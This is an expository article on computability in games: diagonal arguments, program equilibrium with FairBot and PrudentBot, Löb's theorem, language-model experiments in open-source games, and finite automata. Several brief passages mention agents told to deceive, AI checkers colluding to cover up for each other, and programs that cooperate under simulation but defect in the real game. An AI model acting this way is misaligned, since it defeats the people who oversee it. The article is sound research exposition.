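Contrary gives Row's program the same input that the program receives in the real game, so Contrary computes which side Row will lay. If Row's program always finishes, Contrary also finishes and lays the opposite side. This holds for any program Row might buy, so no program that always finishes can match every opponent's coin. Col has the same problem, because Row could use a program that runs Col's and lays the same side.

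Luca Anderlini showed more generally in 1990 that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if all its opponents are machines that optimise. In 2002, Roger Koppl and Barkley Rosser's *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind* treated Conan Doyle's train chase between Holmes and Moriarty as a problem of computability. If either man follows a program that always finishes, the other can run it to predict where he will get off. Holmes can then choose the other station, while Moriarty can be waiting at the same one.

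Losing to Contrary doesn't mean that Row chose a bad program. Her coin is not the best reply to Col's, but any other program that always finishes would also have lost. She can do better only by randomising in a way Contrary can't reproduce. If she tosses a real coin, for example, she wins half the time.

The result also depends on what a player does if his program never finishes. Suppose Holmes and Moriarty each stay on the train to Dover unless his own program outputs "Canterbury". Moriarty's program runs Holmes's and picks the same station. If Holmes's program finishes, Moriarty catches him at the station it picked. If it never finishes, Moriarty's doesn't either, so both men stay on the train and Moriarty catches Holmes at Dover. Moriarty therefore makes the best reply to every possible Holmes. But when Holmes's program runs Moriarty's, neither program finishes, and Moriarty catches Holmes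 without having predicted his choice.

In some games, this kind of luck can help both players. In the deer hunt, a hunter's best reply is to do whatever her partner does. Suppose a hunter takes hares if her program never finishes. Then a program that runs the partner's program and copies its choice always makes the best reply. If both hunters use it, neither program finishes, so both take hares. Each has made the best reply to the other, although they get $1 each instead of the $3 they could have had from the deer.

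Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players can act rationally if they face only a certain natural class of solvable games and opponents whose programs are also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but each set requires its own program, and no program is rational on all of them. For example, Row's program can run the opponent's program and make the best reply. This works against any program that finishes without using the text of Row's program, but it doesn't work against a copy of Row's program, because neither can finish until the other does.

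### When a best reply is harder to compute than an equilibrium

A program can easily compute the 50–50 equilibrium of matching pennies. But Prasad (2009) found in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* that best replies need not be computable even in games with computable equilibria.

The difficulty is that Row's best reply switches from tails to heads as soon as q, the probability that Col lays heads, passes 1/2. Suppose Col sets q by taking some program P and running it on its own text:

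- If P outputs heads after n steps, q = 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
- If P outputs tails after n steps, q = 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
- If P does neither, q = 1/2.

Row can calculate q as accurately as she likes by running P for long enough. But to be sure of making the best reply, she has to lay heads whenever P outputs heads and tails whenever P outputs tails. If P never finishes, she can lay either heads or tails, but she still has to lay one.

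Another diagonal argument shows that no program that always finishes can do this for every P. If a program G did, we could build a program D that takes any program's text, uses G to find Row's coin, and outputs the other side. D would always finish, and given its own text, it would output the opposite of the side G computed for Row.

Row can avoid the problem if she accepts a tiny loss. She can run P for ten steps and, if it hasn't finished, lay either coin. In that case q is within 1/4,096 of 1/2, so choosing the worse coin lowers her expected utility by less than 0.001. Similarly, Prasad's general result is that approximate equilibria and replies that allow for error are computable.

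### A winning strategy that no program can follow

In 1957, Michael Rabin described a game that one player can always win in theory, although no program can compute a winning strategy for him. Tashiro (1997) sets out the rules in *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*. The rules use a program that lists whole numbers without end. We can call the numbers it lists "marked".

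1. Row names a whole number x.
2. Col hears x and names a whole number y.
3. Row hears y and names a position in the list. She wins if the number in that position is x + y, and otherwise Col wins.

A referee can determine the winner by running the program up to the position Row named. Col is sure to win if x + y is unmarked. As long as infinitely many numbers are unmarked, he can find such a y for any x.

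Rabin used a list that leaves infinitely many numbers unmarked, although no program can list infinitely many of those unmarked numbers. If a program could find a winning y for every x, we could run it for x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, writing down x + y each time. Every sum would be unmarked, and since x + y is at least x, the sums would include infinitely many different numbers. No program can produce such a list, so no program can carry out Col's winning strategy.

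The logician Emil Post had shown in 1944 how to construct a list like this. Number all the programs that list numbers, starting with program 0, and run them side by side. When program i first lists a number greater than 2i, mark that number. Every program that lists infinitely many numbers therefore lists at least one marked number. Many numbers still stay unmarked, because only programs 0 to n − 1 can mark a number from 0 to 2n, which leaves at least n + 1 of those 2n + 1 numbers unmarked.

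If Col uses a program that Row can read, she can always beat it. For at least one x, his reply y makes x + y a marked number. She can find such an x by running his program on one number after another while she extends the list.

Tashiro added a game with only two moves. Row names the number of a program, and Col then names a number. Col does best by naming a number that encodes a complete run of Row's program with its own number as input, or 0 if that run would never finish. To play perfectly, Col would have to solve the halting problem. But if both players name their numbers at the same time, a program can check whether any given pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium.

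In both games, the players have infinitely many moves to choose from, so a program can't search every continuation as it could in chess.

### Repeated games

Even when each player has only two possible moves per round, there can be no computable best reply if the game is repeated forever. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. Their programs see all the earlier moves but not each other's text. She proved that Col can use a program to which Row has a best reply, but not a computable one.

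Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, prove results of this kind with strategies that test the other player and punish her if she fails. A simplified version shows how this can work. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Col's program treats Row's moves in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as answers to questions:

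1. In the i-th of these rounds, Row has to say what program i outputs when given its own text. She cooperates to answer "heads" and defects to answer "tails".
2. In all other rounds, she has to cooperate.
3. Col cooperates in every round. Between rounds, he runs each program he has asked about for a few more steps.
4. If a program outputs heads or tails and Row gave the other answer, or if she defects in an ordinary round, Col defects from then on.

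If Row never makes a mistake, her average payoff is 2, because the question rounds become too rare to affect it. If Col starts to defect, Row's average is at most 1. Row has a best reply because a perfect list of answers exists. Every program outputs heads, outputs tails or does neither, and in the last case Col accepts any answer.

But no program can produce it. If Row used a program that never made a mistake, we could run it against Col's to get a correct guess about any program's output, and the argument about G and D rules this out. Whatever program Row uses will eventually answer a question wrongly, and Col will eventually find out. Row's average is then at most 1. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, Fortnow and Whang later found a strategy for Col that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. No program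 comes close to the best reply against this strategy in the long run.

Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved a related result for players who give less weight to later rounds. They asked whether some class of machines could solve its own decision problems. Finite automata, which are programs with a fixed amount of memory, can't. Every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can find it, but Turing machines can't always find best replies to each other, because in many games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some Turing machines have no best reply that a Turing machine could carry out.

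When later rounds count for less, Row loses very little by using a program. If each round has 90% of the weight of the one before, everything after round 100 has less than 0.003% of the total weight. A program could search every way of playing the first 100 rounds against Col, choose the best and cooperate from then on. Row's weighted average would be within 0.0001 of the best possible, although the search would take far too long on a real computer.

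It is also unclear why Col would use a strategy to which Row can't compute a best reply if it doesn't benefit him. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) argues that such a strategy matters only if it is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one that remains an equilibrium after every possible series of moves, because otherwise a rational player wouldn't use it. Nachbar and Zame's strategies meet this condition, but Dargaj and Simonsen note that the strategy in the original result for average payoffs is not known to be part of even an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

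Dargaj and Simonsen showed that, for average payoffs, a two-player game allows a program with a best reply but no computable one exactly when the opponent can limit the most that a player can get in a round. In the prisoner's dilemma, Col can do this to Row by defecting, since she can get 3 if he cooperates but only 1 if he defects. In matching pennies he can't, because she can get 1 whichever side of the coin he plays, provided she knows which it will be. In the repeated game she can find out by running his program on the earlier moves, which are all it uses, and then match the result. Contrary could beat her only because it had her program's text.

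Even without an opponent, an agent can face questions that no program can always answer correctly. *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that is paid for each correct answer about whether a program halts. An agent that always made the best choice would solve the halting problem, so no program can be such an agent. Col's questions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma rely on the same limit. Contrary only has to run Row's program and reverse the result, so it doesn't need hard questions.

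### The argument from time

Two programs can never finish if each must first run the other in full. Suppose they did finish, Row's in r steps and Col's in c steps. Row's program would need at least c steps to run Col's and at least one more to act on the result, so r would be greater than c. By the same reasoning, c would be greater than r, which is impossible. Giving Row a faster computer doesn't help, because it reduces the time each step takes, not the number of steps.

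If only Row's program runs the other, there is no contradiction, but her program needs more steps than Col's, which matters when there is a deadline. Suppose Holmes and Moriarty have equally fast computers and one hour to choose a station, and Holmes's program takes the whole hour. Moriarty can't run it in full and still act on the result. He can predict Holmes's choice only if he finds a shortcut, for example by noticing that most of the calculation doesn't affect the choice.

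### Can a person be unpredictable in principle?

Philosophers had debated a similar argument about people before game theorists applied these ideas to machines. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagined a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option she gets. She knows everything the predictor knows about her and can work out what it implies before she chooses.

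Suppose the predictor's information implied that the chooser would pick A. She would work that out and pick B, so the prediction would be false. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can work it out for herself.

Tossing a coin is a weaker defence against prediction, since someone who guesses between two options will be right half the time. Scriven's chooser tries to prove wrong anyone whose reasoning she can copy. Scriven argued that she may also want to prove wrong a third person who tries to predict both her and the predictor, and that she may know what this person knows. She can't always prove everyone wrong, though. If she has only two options and two people predict different ones, one of them will be right.

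Scriven thought his argument also applied to computers, because it is easy to program one to do the opposite of what is predicted. He did not think the argument refuted determinism, since a choice could have causes, and we could explain it afterwards, even if nobody could have predicted it.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument relies on a hidden premise, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing time at once. The predictor needs enough time to reach a prediction, since otherwise his failure shows only that he needed more, and the chooser needs enough to repeat his calculation and learn what to avoid. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other needs.

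The argument from time shows how this could fail. If the chooser calculates for 1,000 steps and the predictor has to run through all of them, he needs at least 1,001. The chooser then needs at least 1,002 to repeat his calculation, and so on, so no pair of step counts lets each repeat the other's full calculation. The predictor is right if he finishes and the chooser doesn't, but he has to guess if he can't finish.

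Lewis and Richardson thought an ambiguity made the premise easy to miss. For any given chooser, some predictor could calculate enough to predict her, and for any given predictor, some chooser could calculate enough to escape him. Both can be true, but they don't imply that a predictor and a chooser who face each other could both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish, and regarded Scriven's conclusion as a good reason to reject it.

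Scriven could instead suppose that the chooser has no deadline and waits until she has either repeated the prediction or found that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson accepted that she might have any finite amount of time, but not that an endless calculation was possible even in principle. If she has no limit, the predictor could have none either, and both might calculate for ever.

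A deadline makes Contrary predictable in the same way. Suppose Contrary runs Row's program for 1,000 steps and lays heads if the program hasn't produced an answer by then. Row can beat it with a program that wastes 1,000 steps and then lays heads.

### Predicting particular opponents

The diagonal argument rules out a program that always finishes and correctly predicts every opponent it plays. The argument from time rules out two programs that each finish only after running the other in full. Neither argument rules out Row predicting a particular opponent. If Col's program finishes without running hers, she can run it. If she knows that it always finishes within 1,000 steps, she doesn't need to know which program it is until the game begins, provided she then has time to run it. If she is only a spectator, she can predict Contrary by running both players' programs.

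Row can also prove facts about a program without running it. Suppose Col's program runs Row's for a million steps, ignores the result and lays heads. If Row ran this program, she would have to simulate a million steps of her own reasoning. But she can see from the last instruction that Col will lay heads, so her program can lay heads at once.

No method of proof can work for every opponent, because such a method would be a universal predictor, which Contrary defeats. But two programs can each prove something about the other without getting stuck in a loop, and some programs use such proofs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

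## Can programs that read each other's code avoid an endless loop?

Researchers have found three ways for programs to respond to each other without looping forever. A program can compare its own code with the opponent's, prove something about the opponent, or run the opponent with a small chance of stopping at each step. Researchers developed these methods mainly for the prisoner's dilemma, where two rational players who can't read each other's programs both defect.

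In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it acts. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning no player could do better by switching programs while the others keep theirs. Preston McAfee studied the idea in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Rubinstein's book also covers it, but Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. Binmore suggested in 1987 that players modelled as machines could exchange their code numbers before a game. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Binmore nevertheless rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

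Row might start with a simple program:

1. Run Col's program on the two texts.
2. Do whatever it does.

As Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in the AXRP interview, this works if Row submits her program first and Col responds to it. Col gets 2 if his program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so he makes it cooperate. But if both players submit Row's program, neither ever finishes, just as when both deer hunters used a program that copied the other's choice.

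### Comparing the texts

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all avoided the loop with a program that later authors called CliqueBot:

1. If the opponent's text is identical to this program's text, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so this is a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot never loops because it never runs its opponent or predicts what the opponent will do. It only checks whether the two programs' texts match, which is enough because identical programs with matching inputs do the same thing. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot by defecting while it cooperates.

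But two CliqueBots defect against each other if their texts differ even trivially, for example if one has an extra space or states the rule as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds that two versions in different programming languages would also defect. To cooperate, the players therefore have to agree on an exact text beforehand.

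### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

LaVictoire and colleagues wanted a program that could recognise a cooperative opponent however its author had written it. They called their first attempt FairBot:

1. Search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with this program.
2. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The proof must follow the rules of a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If the system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it.

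When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft in 2012. This is harder to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both should fail to find a proof and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement P could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a reliable system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

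The proof of Löb's theorem uses self-reference, as diagonal arguments do. Assume that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". We can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L, it can prove P.
2. So if L is provable, P is provable, and by our assumption P is then true.
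3. We have just shown that if L is provable, P is true, which is what L says. The system can reproduce this argument, so L is provable.
4. By step 1, P is provable too.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the statement "Row's FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "Col's FairBot cooperates".

1. We can see from the programs that if B is provable, A is true, and that if A is provable, B is true.
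2. If "A and B" is provable, A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. The system can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

This argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. They can even use different formal systems, within limits.

The argument from Löb's theorem works equally well with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs prove that they will both defect, and so they do, even though each looks more trusting than FairBot. The outcome therefore depends on which proof the programs look for. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, compared this kind of proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

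### Proofs of limited length

FairBot might never finish running, because it could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small to complete any proof, both FairBots defect. But Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two FairBots cooperate whenever both their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

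Two programs can't both finish if each has to run the other in full. FairBots avoid this because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and a proof that a search will succeed can be much shorter than a record of the search. Searching through every possible proof is still hopelessly slow, since even an alphabet of two symbols gives more than 10³⁰ texts of 100 characters.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a proof system for such programs and checks its results with the proof checker Lean. It also solves the open problem of what happens when a FairBot with limited search meets the program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent will. We can work out the answer if both programs have the same search limit and swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other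 without changing the length of any proof. If FairBot found a proof that the other program would cooperate, the same swap would turn it into a proof that FairBot would defect. The other program would find that proof and defect, contradicting the first proof. So neither finds a proof, and FairBot defects while the other program cooperates.

FairBot also does well against a version of Contrary that runs its opponent's program and does the opposite. If FairBot could prove that Contrary would cooperate, FairBot would cooperate and Contrary would defect, so there can't be such a proof. FairBot therefore defects and Contrary cooperates, which gives FairBot 3 even though it didn't predict what Contrary would do.

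FairBot has more trouble with cooperative opponents that are hard to analyse. Even if a large neural network is certain to cooperate, FairBot defects if it can't prove this within its limit.

### Should a program exploit unconditional cooperators?

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both of these statements:

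- The opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. In the second proof, it may use the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom. Without this axiom, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot defects against a defector, because an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector will cooperate.

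LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of a person who has a cold and would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and made her much sicker, but it hasn't, so formally she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative virus. Yet nobody would think she was obliged to cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

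Oesterheld was less sure that it is a mistake to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator if a strategic opponent may have submitted it. Suppose Col chooses his program at random from a list. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first, the third only with those that would cooperate with the second, and so on. If Row's program exploits the first, it gains 1 whenever Col draws that program, but the second program will defect against it. So whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator depends on where it probably came from.

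### Simulating with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to make simulation work without proofs. His program, which we can call Grounded FairBot, needs a small probability ε:

1. With probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

If two Grounded FairBots meet, each will probably start by simulating the other, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. But each simulation has a chance ε of stopping the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in it cooperates and every program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate.

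Let n be the expected number of simulations in the chain. With probability 1 − ε, the program runs one simulation, which leads to n more on average. So n = (1 − ε)(1 + n), which gives n = (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.01, a program runs 99 nested simulations on average.

The two programs can finish because each runs the other afresh, with new random choices, and doesn't have to reproduce what the other does in the game. When Row's program runs Col's program, that run may be much shorter than the real one. Grounded FairBot therefore uses the opponent's whole program but gets from it only one action that the opponent might take.

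To find out whether Col could gain by submitting something else, suppose Row uses Grounded FairBot and Col's program cooperates with probability p. Row cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's utility is 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates herself. Col's expected utility is therefore

1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, Col's expected payoff increases with p, so Col does best by always cooperating and getting 2. With ε = 0.01, a program that always defects gets 1.02. A smaller ε lowers a defector's payoff but makes the simulations take longer.

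Oesterheld compares Grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. His program in effect simulates a repeated game.

Grounded FairBot can get stuck simulating an opponent that never finishes. The method also fails if the opponent can distinguish a simulation from the real game, because it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. The model rules this out by giving the opponent the same input in both cases.

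### Do the three methods work together?

The table shows what each program does against some simple opponents, assuming that the proof searches are long enough.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
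| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects with probability 1 − ε |

Players may also choose different methods. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot, Grounded FairBot and a slightly changed PrudentBot all cooperate with each other. PrudentBot needs the change because Grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a defector. None of the three cooperates with CliqueBot.

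The proof for FairBot and Grounded FairBot again uses Löb's theorem. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Grounded FairBot will. Grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot, so it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does. Therefore, if it is provable that Grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that Grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable.

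### More than two players

With three players, Oesterheld's original method can run forever. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. When ε is 0.01, that average is 1.98, so the number of simulations can keep growing.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes programs that avoid an endless loop by each choosing a depth before simulating anything. A program reads down a list of random numbers until it finds one below ε, and its depth is the number of entries before that one. At depth 0 it acts without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, but gives them the list with some entries removed from the front, so they start at a smaller depth.

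If the programs share the list, they can sustain any outcome the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold her to by punishing her. If each program has its own list, some of these outcomes are no longer equilibria. Cooper and colleagues use a story about three pirates to show why.

The three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9, whatever the third does. Two pirates can therefore punish a defector, but only if both hire a lawyer at the same time.

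Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. It bases this choice on a random number that stays the same throughout any one player's simulations, so each of the other programs simulates it as either always defecting or always cooperating. Without a shared list, the other two programs detect the defection independently, so both detect it with probability only 9/16. The first pirate still expects 10.75 gold pieces if they respond by hiring lawyers, and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are more than 10, so honest cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. Cooper and colleagues also proved that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot produce every equilibrium that comparing texts allows.

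### Language models that read and write programs

Early tournaments showed how hard it was to use an opponent's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recounts that in a 2013 contest between programs that could read each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. In another early tournament, as Oesterheld remembered it, some programs searched their opponent's text for friendly words, and the winner included those words but defected anyway.

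Language models can often predict what a program will do by reading its code, without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they replaced all the names with meaningless strings. The models did worse with strategies that made random choices. This test involves no loop, because the opponent ignores the strategy's code.

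In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the 10 runs had 10 stages. At every stage after the first, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new programs could read each other while they played. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid.

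The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. But the agents kept responding to each other. Another language model, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. So most of the modelling took place between games, when the agents could study a finished program and had no loop to avoid.

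Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types of agent become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either honest or deceptive agents was stable. In the coin game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search directly for best replies. The model reads the opponent's program, writes a response, and revises it based on its score and tests of whether the code runs. They report that this worked in several coordination games and a foraging task on a grid. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also puts opponents' code in a language model's prompt and asks for a best reply. Such methods can succeed against particular opponents even though no program can find a best reply to every opponent.

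Glass replaced programs with short documents in plain English. In his game, the first player can either share 60 units equally with the second or take them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the first player's document required. Nine strategies played in all 81 combinations. The winner was Mirror, which shares only with players who would share with it. Always taking came last, and always sharing came second to last. These rankings depend on which strategies Glass included.

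When Mirror meets Mirror, the documents don't determine the result, because it is consistent for both players to share and also for both to take. The model chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did too, and they agreed with the first model on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. Glass points out that this shows a disposition of the models rather than a property of the strategy. A model that expected the worst could read the same documents and decide that both players should take.

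### Credible code and too many equilibria

All these equilibria require each player to run the program they show. If Col could show Row a FairBot and then run a program that always defects, he would get 3 and she would get 0. Players may also prefer to keep their code secret. Oesterheld gave the example of firms that don't want competitors to know how their trading algorithms work.

A player often knows something about an opponent's program but can't read all of it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program the opponent has submitted. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation and led to more cooperation in simulated evolution. They also see a risk in this, because AI agents used to check each other's work could cooperate by covering up for each other.

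Even with perfect transparency, the players have to choose among many equilibria. Two programs that ignore what they read and always defect are in equilibrium, just as two FairBots are. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of expected utilities that independent strategies could achieve, as long as each player gets at least as much as she could get if the others tried to minimize her payoff. For example, Col might always cooperate while Row cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives Row 2.4 and Col 1.2. Row can enforce this with a program that defects against any program except the one she demands from Col, because he then gets at most 1 by refusing.

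FairBot and Grounded FairBot aren't designed to make the best reply to every opponent, and PrudentBot corrects only one of their mistakes. No program does well against everybody, because someone can always write an opponent that recognises its code and defects against it alone. Oesterheld acknowledged in the AXRP interview that researchers have no formal definition of the robustness they want from these programs. Researchers agree that a stray space in the code shouldn't matter, but it is less clear how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time.

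## What happens when memory is limited or thinking has a cost?

FairBot may have to search an astronomical number of texts to find a proof about its opponent. Most players, human or artificial, have far less time and memory than such a search would need. Game theorists model these limits by capping the size of a player's program or by reducing the player's payoff according to how much computation it uses. These limits can make cooperation an equilibrium in games where perfectly rational players would defect, but they can also leave a game with no equilibrium.

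### Players as finite automata

In 1981, Robert Aumann proposed modelling strategies for repeated games as finite automata. According to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026), he did so because many of the standard strategies need infinite memory, which no real player has. An automaton has a fixed number of states, which serve as its memory. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state.

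Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, needs two states.

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

A diagram of this automaton would have two circles, with an arrow labelled "opponent defects" from circle 1 to circle 2 and an arrow labelled "opponent cooperates" from circle 2 to circle 1. Each circle would also have an arrow looping back to itself. The automaton's only memory is its current state, so if the opponent always cooperates, its memory is the same in round 50 as in round 5.

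### Too small to count the rounds

Suppose Row and Col play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times and both know when it will end. By backward induction, they defect in every round and get 100 points each. Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that if the complexity of their strategies is limited, they can cooperate in equilibrium while still maximising their utility within that limit. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that if each player's strategy is a finite automaton, it is enough for each automaton to have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

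Suppose each player may use up to 99 states, and both choose tit for tat. They cooperate in all 100 rounds and get 200 each. Row could get 201 by cooperating 99 times and defecting in the last round. Defecting earlier doesn't help, because Col copies her in the next round and she loses at least as much as she gained. But an automaton can defect for the first time in round 100 only if it enters a new state in every round. If it returned to an earlier state while Col was still cooperating, it would repeat the same moves and never defect. Row would therefore need 100 states, one more than she is allowed, so tit for tat is a best reply.

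Neyman's theorem also covers automata large enough to count the rounds. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states it for any whole number k and any long enough game of T rounds. If both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some mixed-strategy equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. For example, when k is 3, an automaton may have up to T³ states, but it needs only T to count the rounds.

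These equilibria use up the states that a player could otherwise use to count rounds. Rubinstein illustrates this with a simpler game in which the players also send each other messages. Suppose there are 100 rounds and each automaton has 1,002 states. Each player picks one of 1,000 messages at random, and cooperation ends unless the opponent keeps repeating it. An automaton needs about one state for each message it can repeat, so to count to the last round after one particular message, Row would have to take about 99 states away from other messages. She would gain a little with probability 1/1,000, but would fail to repeat the right message with probability 99/1,000. Neyman's players can't send separate messages, so they encode them in their early moves.

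In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis found how large the automata must be before cooperation breaks down. *Computer Science and Game Theory* summarises their results for a game of n rounds in which each player gets 3 points for a round of mutual cooperation. If both automata have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. But if at least one automaton has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), every long enough game has an equilibrium in which both players average more than 3 − ε points per round.

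This is probably not why people cooperate. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) object that the equilibria for larger automata use very complicated strategies. Rubinstein doubts that people would follow backward induction even in a short game with plenty of time to think, because proof by induction is not part of everyday reasoning. The centipede experiments support him, since students who could surely keep count of four moves rarely stopped at the first.

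### When players prefer simpler automata

In *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), Rubinstein lets each player choose an automaton with any finite number of states. The game repeats forever, and players care first about their average payoff. If two automata give the same payoff, players prefer the one with fewer states.

Even this slight preference for simplicity undermines tit for tat. If both players use it, neither ever defects, so neither automaton ever enters state 2. Row can switch to a one-state automaton that always cooperates, which gets the same payoff. But Col's best reply to that is to defect every time. The threat of punishment keeps the players cooperating, but each prefers to drop the state that punishes because it is never used.

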